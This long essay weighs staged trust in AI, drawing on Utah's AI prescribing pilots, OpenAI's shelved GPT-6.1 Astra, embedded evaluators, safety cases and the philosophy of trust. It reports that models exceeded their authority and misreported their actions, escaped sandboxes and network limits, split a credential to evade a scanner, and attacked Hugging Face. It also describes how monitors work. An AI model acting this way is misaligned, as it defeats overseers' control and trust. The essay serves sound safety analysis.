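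The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about. Agreement between a doctor and the system also doesn't show how the patients fared. The early evidence on patient safety is mildly reassuring. About three months into the pilot, the state wrote on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also wrote that outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities, and that it was too early for firm conclusions.

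The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wanted the pilot suspended. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter complaining that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Officials refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good answer about patients in the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's complaint that its doctors had no say in the plan to remove that approval.

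### A second pilot with a written pass mark

In October 2026, Utah allowed an app from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments. The app scores a patient's acne from facial photographs, then chooses a drug based on the score and the patient's medical history. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives the conditions for moving between phases, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the numbers of patients.

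| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted drugs | About 190 | Eight acne treatments applied to the skin |
| Can start a new prescription | No | Yes |
| Doctors review before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review everything after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Monthly sampling after that | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |
| Pass mark for the next phase | None in the contract | At least 95% agreement with doctors and no missed "hard stops" |

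A hard stop is a case that the app must hand to a doctor at once because the patient does not qualify for the drug. The two conditions let the state treat errors according to their seriousness. If each of the first 100 patients received one prescription, doctors could disagree with five of the prescriptions and the app would still pass, but one missed hard stop would keep it in the first phase. The second condition is weaker than it looks if few patients need a hard stop, because the app would have few chances to miss one.

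Nolla's app has more authority than Doctronic's system, yet doctors review fewer of its cases before it acts alone, probably because less can go wrong. The most common side effects of the creams and gels are redness, dryness and peeling, whereas a mistake with a blood thinner can be fatal.

The comparison also shows that whether a system passes can depend on the exact wording of the pass mark. If Utah had required 95% agreement from Doctronic, the system would have failed on the first doctor's opinion (91%) and passed on the more generous count (97%). Regulators who choose between the two after seeing the results can decide whether the system passes.

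The state seems to have learned from the earlier dispute. Nolla met the licensing board before its pilot began, and a doctor the board chose will oversee the reviews, which reduces the company's influence over its own record.

### OpenAI withholds a model

AI developers face the same decision when they release a model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. In late September it shelved the release because of its own test results.

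The new model was less likely to give up on a difficult task, but also more likely to carry on without asking permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work.

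These faults are especially serious for anyone who relies on an agent's account of its work. A programmer who cannot watch every command may read the agent's summary instead, and a misleading summary hides the actions she would have wanted to stop. The tests also support the last step of staged permission. A company that had gained some confidence in GPT-6 Astra and switched to the new version without further checks would have ended up with a more persistent agent that was worse at staying within its limits.

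OpenAI gave up a planned launch, so this is evidence that a developer will sometimes apply the rule to itself. However, OpenAI itself set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. Withholding a release also does not prevent accidents inside the company. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model, still in training, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later.

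### Letting outsiders see the record

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can look at training data and failed tests and ask staff about them, while someone who tests only the finished model has to take the company's word for much of what happened during training.

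Anthropic's first choice for an embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic would pay Accenture for the work and already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

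The next arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, was stronger. Anthropic had admitted six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to redact information in a few categories agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

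Anthropic compares this to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company acknowledges the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that the law requires banks to let their supervisors in, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

OpenAI's preparations were less smooth. In October it dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

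Under Apollo's terms, a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on questions such as whether training rewarded models for working against their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

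The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He seems right about the terms, because OpenAI gives the evaluators "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Even so, four months inside the company should let Apollo check claims that outsiders would otherwise have to accept on OpenAI's word.

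### Can the threshold move for ever?

Critics can object that withholding trust "until there is a record" has no natural end, because a sceptic who has seen 1,000 good cases can ask for 10,000, and then for 10,000 harder ones. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the *Los Angeles Times* that AI systems that practise medicine alone must meet very high standards, as humans must, and added, "I don't think they can meet that burden". He may be right about current systems, but a company cannot know what it would have to show unless he says what result would change his mind.

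Writing the threshold down first partly solves this problem. If Nolla's app reaches 95% agreement and misses no hard stops, an official who still refuses to let it advance will have to explain why. Doctronic has no pass mark to protect it in this way. Oskowitz said in January that tens of thousands of patients could use its system in the first year, yet seven months after the start it was still in the first phase, which was meant to cover 250 patients. Either far fewer patients had come than the company hoped, or officials had kept full review in place beyond the agreed number. Without a pass mark, an outsider cannot tell whether a delay reflects the system's performance or the officials' nervousness, or whether a later promotion was deserved.

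Some changes to a threshold are fair. Oskowitz says that Doctronic can tune its system to approve more renewals, now that doctors have found some of its refusals too cautious. A more permissive system might also approve cases that the old one rightly passed to a doctor, so the old results would be weaker evidence about the new version. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, also warns that sellers may change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. It is reasonable to ask for a new count after such a change, but much harder to defend asking for one when the system, the task and the known dangers have all stayed the same.

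Human performance can also keep the threshold from being set too high. In the Utah pilot, the second doctor sided with the AI in roughly two-thirds of the renewals that the first doctor had questioned. If doctors disagree this often about difficult cases, no system could agree with all of them, and requiring 100% agreement would mean withholding trust permanently.

A deadline also helps, because it pushes someone to decide. Doctronic's agreement lasts 12 months, and the state can extend it once, by up to another 12. But the permission lapses if the state does nothing, so an official who would rather not decide can let the time run out. Any patients who would have been better off with the system would then go without it, and nobody would have had to justify that.

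## The case for using AI before it has proved itself

Some people think that withholding trust from AI does too much harm, because patients go without a useful system while officials hesitate. They agree that a record is worth having, but point out that it exists only if someone uses the system first. Testers can produce part of it in a laboratory, but not the part that depends on real customers and on tasks the testers never thought of. Delay also has victims, though they are harder to identify. A driverless car that kills someone makes the news, but nobody can name the person who would have survived if such cars had gone on sale a year earlier.

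### Learning by use

OpenAI calls its version of this view iterative deployment, which means releasing increasingly capable AI systems in steps and using what people learn from each release to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI were to jump from solving toy problems to changing the world, nobody could learn much from today's systems, and developers should treat them with unusual caution. OpenAI reasoned this way when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects progress to be continuous, so that people can learn about the next system from the current one, and it concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI's earlier *Our approach to AI safety* also says that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI.

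The doctrine has exceptions for models whose risks outweigh their benefits. OpenAI may limit such a model to trusted users or constrained settings, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself. OpenAI also warns that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the doctrine for favouring a model's release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under that burden of proof, developers who learn about dangers mainly by releasing models can treat a lack of evidence as a reason to go ahead.

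Using a model under monitoring can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this happened when a limited number of the company's staff used a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them on a public website. In another, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together later.

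OpenAI paused access and turned these incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI gives no counts, so an outsider cannot tell how large the improvement was. But the episode supports the claim that use reveals problems that tests miss. The problems stayed manageable because few people had the model and someone was watching it.

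However, gathering a record of an AI's performance can itself do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. No customer was using the agents, but an agent under test is already in use, in the sense that it can act on the world, so the people running the test need to oversee it.

OpenAI changed its practice after the incident. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also held its largest planned training run while it looked for evidence of good behaviour in smaller ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI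 delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company again paused training of its most advanced models in late September, and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now writes safety cases and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The company accepts that these requirements slow its releases. It still practices iterative deployment, releasing models in stages and learning from each one, but it now asks for more evidence before moving to the next stage, which brings the practice much closer to staged permission.

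Some evidence suggests that the lessons last. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that tempts a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. OpenAI reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI trained the models and designed the test. The improvement also did not fully carry over to the next model, the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

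### Half a million lives

The best-known estimate of the harm caused by waiting concerns driverless cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND compared allowing the cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the model they built for the comparison. The user enters assumptions about how much people will drive, how the safety of ordinary cars will change, how quickly people will adopt driverless cars, how safe those cars are at first, how fast they improve, and whether old ones can receive upgrades. The model then calculates how many people would die each year with and without driverless cars. It doesn't predict any of the inputs, so its results are only as accurate as the user's assumptions.

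The researchers ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of them in detail.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | By 2040 |
| They account for 80% of miles driven in the United States | 2060 | 2070 |
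| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the report's finding that early release saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all of them in the long term. Waiting saved nearly as many lives only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which the researchers thought implausible.

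Part of the gain from early release comes from learning by use, since cars that drive more miles improve sooner. But in the two detailed scenarios, early release makes the cars nearly perfect only about five years sooner. Much of the gain comes from the fact that people replace their cars slowly, so a late start leaves many of them at the wheel for decades longer. Slow replacement is less of a problem with software. A company can give an agent to its entire staff in a week, so if it waits six months, it loses roughly six months of benefits. That may still be a lot if the software would have prevented deaths.

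A bigger difficulty is that the model assumes the cars are 10% safer. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars covered a tenth of all miles, about 370 fewer people would die each year if the cars were 10% safer, and about 370 more if they were 10% more dangerous, assuming that deaths are proportional to miles. Early on, it might be impossible to tell which was happening. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had already warned that nobody may be able to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road, and Kalra herself asked how anyone would know that the cars had reached a given level of safety before they were widely used. Her results are a strong argument against waiting for near-perfection, but they do not show that it is safe to release a car whose safety is unknown.

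Kalra also worried that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of any outcome. Her report therefore suggests a safety standard between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Her spouse was president of a company developing driverless vehicles at the time, though RAND says neither he nor his companies influenced the research.

### Could agents handle more freedom than they get?

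In its February 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic similarly argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 for the longest one in a thousand turns. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that existing models could already have worked alone for longer. Anthropic also cites its own staff's use of the agent. Between August and December, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

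Both findings have other explanations. Users may have brought more ambitious tasks, and the product improved. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic's staff know the agent unusually well, and Claude judged whether the agent had succeeded. Anthropic also released better models during those months, so the staff may have stepped in less because the agent had improved rather than because they had been too cautious before.

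Anthropic also compares its figures with the evaluator METR's estimate that the model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this estimate is not directly comparable with its own figure of 45 minutes. METR's figure is the time a human would need, and an agent may do the same work much faster. METR also tests models in an idealised setting where mistakes have no real consequences. Finally, the model succeeds at tasks of that length only half the time. A company would be unlikely to leave an agent unsupervised on work it fails that often, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much freedom to give it.

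Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim as well, because it earns more when customers hand more work to its models.

Anthropic makes a better case against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes. It argues that such rules create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that what matters is whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that Claude Code's users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A rule that made them approve each command would direct their attention to the decisions they mostly leave to the agent. Anthropic is still arguing for oversight, but of a different kind.

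### How people react when a machine errs

People may also give machines too little freedom because they judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants forecast, for example, how well business students would do on their course, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Participants first saw how accurate the model was, how accurate a human was, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next forecasts or a human's, which in some experiments were the participant's own.

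The model forecast more accurately than people, whose forecasts had 15% to 29% more error on the student task. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm appreciation*. In one experiment, participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and could revise their guess after receiving advice. They all received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others from people. On average, they moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% if they thought people had. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate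 and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which reduced their accuracy.

The two results are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, while the drop that Dietvorst and colleagues found came after people had watched an algorithm perform. People may start out too trusting and become too suspicious after they first see an error.

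Experiments with language models offer less direct evidence. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice in addressing societal and personal challenges*, Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023) showed more than 3,000 Americans advice written by ChatGPT. Those who knew an AI had written it thought the AI less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were as willing to follow it. The study does not replicate the 2015 experiments, because participants did not see the AI fail at a task with a known answer. But it suggests that what people say about an AI's competence is a poor guide to whether they will take its advice.

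These experiments support early use only up to a point. If people overreact to errors, a manager may cancel a good system after one embarrassing failure, and waiting for her to feel comfortable could take years. But her impressions during a trial would be just as unreliable, so she still needs to count the errors made by both the system and people. Letting staff correct the system may also help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst et al., 2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

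### A pilot that produces both work and evidence

Suppose the company with the online shop tries its coding agent on 300 small repairs over three months. The agent works on a copy of the shop, without access to customers' data, and a programmer reads every repair before it goes live. As before, a repair takes her an hour by hand and ten minutes to check. She rejects 30 of the agent's attempts and does those repairs herself.

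The checking takes 50 hours and the rejected repairs another 30, so the company spends 80 hours on work that would otherwise have taken 300. The company also has the following record.

| Type of repair | Attempts | Rejected | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Page layout | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Prices and discounts | 50 | 18 | 36% |
| All repairs | 300 | 30 | 10% |

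If the company had waited for someone else to prove the agent reliable, it would have spent the full 300 hours and learned nothing about how the agent performs on its own shop. Releasing everything unread would have saved the 50 hours of checking, but 30 faulty repairs, 18 of them involving prices, would have reached customers, and the company might never have found out how many there were.

The company can use the record to treat each job differently. It can keep the agent away from prices, continue reading the layout repairs, and consider checking descriptions only after release. It should first have a colleague check the programmers' own repairs in the same way. If the programmers get 3% of descriptions wrong, the agent's 2% error rate is no reason to drop it, even if its three mistakes were irritating.

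The figures are invented, and they depend on the programmer catching every failure. The pilot would be less worthwhile if the agent could do damage before she read anything. OpenAI's model escaped from its sandbox, so the copy of the shop is not a complete safeguard either.

### When is it reasonable to skip the checks?

There is a strong case for using AI early under oversight, but a much narrower one for relying on it early without supervision. OpenAI caught its model's failures because staff were monitoring it, and Anthropic wants people to remain able to intervene. RAND's driverless cars carry passengers with no human check, but only after they are safer than the alternative.

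How much evidence the company needs before it stops checking depends on what an undetected failure would cost. Suppose a check costs $10 of a programmer's time. Skipping it saves money on average if the chance of failure multiplied by the cost of a failure is less than $10. A wrong product description might cost $100 to correct, so the company can skip the check if the agent fails less than one time in ten. The pilot suggests that it does. A wrong discount might cost $20,000 in orders that the shop has to honour, so the agent would have to fail less than once in 2,000 repairs to justify skipping that check. Even if the agent had made no mistakes with prices, 50 repairs would have been far too few to show a failure rate that low.

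If a mistake is easy to undo, a company can learn from it and may reasonably stop checking the AI's work early. But some actions look easier to reverse than they are. An OpenAI model publicly posted a technique for training a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest credited it. The post did no harm, but if the model had posted a customer's medical records, OpenAI could not have recovered those either.

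The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, takes this argument to its limit. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligent AI has a decent chance of causing extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. MIRI is right that nobody could learn from such a failure afterwards. It is less fair when it suggests that OpenAI counts only evidence from building ever more advanced models, because OpenAI also tests models in secure settings before release. MIRI and OpenAI disagree mainly about whether experience with weaker systems would reveal the danger in time.

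The dollar calculation also assumes that the company pays for its own mistakes. If customers pay for them, skipping checks may be profitable for the company even when it is harmful overall. Phil Koopman, an engineer who works on driverless car safety, raises the same problem with lives instead of money in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* He imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 are children hit at school crossings by cars that ran red lights. He doubts that the public would accept this, and he thinks it would have good reason not to. In a milder example, wealthy passengers become perfectly safe while the risk to pedestrians triples.

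Koopman would allow self-driving cars before they are perfect, but he wants them to be no worse than human drivers overall and to add no substantial risk for any identifiable group, such as pedestrians. His second condition adds to RAND's model, which counts total deaths but doesn't break them down by group.

Defenders of early release can reply that delay also harms people who never agreed to it, including pedestrians whom human drivers kill. This is a good reply when the new system is known to be safer. When its safety is unknown, the people who want the benefits should, as far as possible, be the ones who take the risk. Ken DiCross, who leaves his presentations to AI, takes the risk himself because he can correct a wrong slide and bear the embarrassment, whereas Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test.

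## The view that a good record is not enough

Suppose a company follows staged permission exactly and its coding agent passes every threshold. An engineer might still object to leaving the agent unsupervised because the company knows how often it succeeded but not why. A philosopher might also object, on the grounds that nobody can trust a machine, however well it performs, because trust is a relationship between people who can care about and answer to each other. A good explanation of the agent's behaviour would answer the engineer's objection but not the philosopher's.

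### Why the reasons for success matter

Two agents might each repair 150 product descriptions without a mistake. One checks how the shop's pages depend on each other before it edits anything, and the other copies the layout of the most similar page. When the shop adds a new type of page, the copying agent starts to break it. Nobody could have predicted this by comparing their records, which were identical.

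A record without an explanation is weaker evidence about an AI agent than about a drug. Doctors recommended aspirin for about 70 years before researchers found out how it relieves pain. Aspirin's record is good evidence because a tablet made this year contains the same drug as one made ten years ago, and it works the same way whether or not a doctor is watching. But a developer may replace an AI model after a few months, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

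### What a safety case adds to a success count

Engineers supply the missing explanation in a safety case, an argument that the evidence shows a system is safe enough. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) ties the argument to the setting where the system will operate, so a case for one job does not cover another. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that the argument must be defensible, so it should hold up when someone looks for faults in it.

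The company with the online shop could write a short safety case for releasing its agent's repairs to product descriptions unread.

| Part | What the company would write |
|---|---|
| Claim | Releasing these repairs unread will do no more harm than releasing the programmers' own repairs unread. |
| Argument | The agent gets descriptions wrong no more often than the programmers do, it cannot change prices, and staff can undo a bad repair within an hour. |
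| Evidence | The pilot, in which a programmer rejected 3 of 150 repairs; the same count for the programmers' own work; a day of deliberate attempts to make the agent change a price; a rehearsal of undoing a repair. |
| Limits | The case covers descriptions only, and only this version of the model. Full review resumes if either changes, or if the agent gets past a restriction. |

The success count supports only the first step of the argument. If the agent can reach the prices, the claim fails even though the count is accurate. A critic can also challenge each step separately, which is hard to do when the report states only that the agent is 98% reliable.

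*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four categories. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it would not cause one even though it could, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. An argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it becomes harder to make as systems become more capable. The developer then has to argue that the system would behave well even if it had the chance to do harm. A clean record gathered under tight controls is poor evidence for this, because the system never had that chance.

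Safety cases can also fail. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record made them less careful, so they treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the danger.

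### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability adds unplanned complexity.

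The technical part of the guidelines covers three defences: training the model to behave well, containing it, and monitoring it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the measures. Developers should look for training tasks in which a model can earn a high score by cheating, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and prevent automated graders from seeing a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. A model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its real reasoning, and developers would then lose one of their main sources of evidence about why it acts as it does.

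*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of who decides whether a training run goes ahead. After the training team writes its safety case, another team member looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond, and the case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. An automatic pause would probably have shortened the incident of 20 September, when OpenAI took more than two hours to stop a run after its monitoring system raised the alarm.

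The dissent report is a sensible defence against the Nimrod problem because it makes it somebody's job to find fault. But the dissenter and the leaders with vetoes all work for OpenAI, which loses time and money when a run stops.

Most of the measures would make training safer even if nobody understood the model, because they limit what it can do or detect bad behaviour as it happens. OpenAI accepts that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and other security measures. The guidelines include one direct attempt to explain behaviour. After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause in training, for example by removing one element and seeing whether the bad behaviour disappears. Knowing the cause is a much better basis for predicting the next failure than counting past ones.

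In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it fully followed the guidelines, but he doubts they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wants OpenAI to count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it. He is right, because a blocked attempt shows that containment worked but also that the model would have misbehaved if it could, and a company that counted only harm would record just the success.

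### What developers can learn from inside a model

Developers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text. In principle, this could reveal that two agents with the same record succeed for different reasons.

Developers already use activations for monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI runs classifiers that inspect the activations at every token (a word or part of a word). The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

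Developers typically train a classifier of this kind on activations from harmless cases and from cases of misbehaviour, such as a model stealing a password, so that it learns to tell them apart. It can then raise an alarm without depending on the model's account of its work. But it does not explain why the model stole the password, and it may miss kinds of misbehaviour that its examples did not include. A month without alarms is therefore only modest evidence that nothing went wrong.

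Goodfire, one of the four outside groups that OpenAI admitted in November, will study model internals to monitor training runs and find the causes of faults. This could improve the explanation in a safety case. But no developer can yet inspect a frontier model's internals and conclude that the model will behave well when nobody is watching.

Behaviour is hard to explain even when investigators have written records of it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the outside investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They said these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing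 key details. So the explanation of one set of agents' behaviour depended partly on other agents that the investigators did not trust.

Apollo Research's assessment shows how much a safety case can depend on detection. Mowshowitz lists the four claims that Apollo will test at OpenAI:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
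- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

If the last claim is false, the evidence for the second and third is much weaker, because Apollo could mistake hidden subversion for good behaviour.

### Why some philosophers say that people cannot trust machines

The philosophical objection would remain even if developers could explain everything a model did. It starts from the distinction between trust and reliance that Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier imagines that someone has poisoned food in the local shop. Customers may have to keep shopping there, and may count on new security guards to deter the poisoner, but they no longer trust the people around them. They are relying on other people's fear of the guards, whereas trust would require relying on those people's good will.

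Baier writes that people who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed" when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later philosophers often dropped "let down" from that phrase and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal. The omission matters for AI because betrayal suggests disloyalty, which is hard to attribute to a coding agent, while a person can let someone down simply by failing to do what they committed to do. If the agent deletes a database, its users may be disappointed in the agent and let down by the company that told them it was safe.

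Mark Ryan applies the distinction to machines in *In AI We Trust* (2020), written after a European Commission expert group had called for "trustworthy AI". He sorts theories of trust into three types. On rational theories, you trust someone when you predict that they will do what you need and act on that prediction. Affective theories also require them to be moved by good will, and normative theories also require that you can hold them responsible. Ryan argues that AI fails the affective and normative tests because it has no feelings towards its users and cannot bear responsibility. It passes the rational test, but he thinks that rational trust is just reliance. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it.

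Ryan's point about motives is weaker than his point about responsibility. Apollo is testing whether models covertly work against their developers. A model that did so would behave much like a person of ill will, whether or not it felt anything. But it still could not compensate a customer, lose a licence or feel ashamed.

Baier's account of trust also fits AI agents better than her emphasis on good will suggests. She treats trust as entrusting someone with the care of a particular thing, with some discretion about how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple is untrustworthy as a babysitter, even if he means well. An AI agent fails in the same way if a company asks it to fix a page's layout and it also rewrites the prices. OpenAI found a similar fault in GPT-6.1 Astra and could see that it mattered without a theory of the model's feelings.

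### Asking about trustworthiness instead

Onora O'Neill's work offers a way to avoid much of this argument. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), she criticises polling people about how much they trust institutions without examining whether those institutions deserve it. In a 2013 talk, she said that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, rather than to increase trust in general. To judge who is trustworthy, she looks for competence, honesty and reliability.

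By this standard, whether developers' trust in AI rose from 31% to 87% matters much less than whether OpenAI is competent to test its models and honest about the results, and whether outsiders can check. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may speak to, and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating. The review is useful because those tests supply evidence for OpenAI's safety cases. But as Mowshowitz notes, none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A safety case that depends on staff answering alarms needs a record showing that they reliably do.

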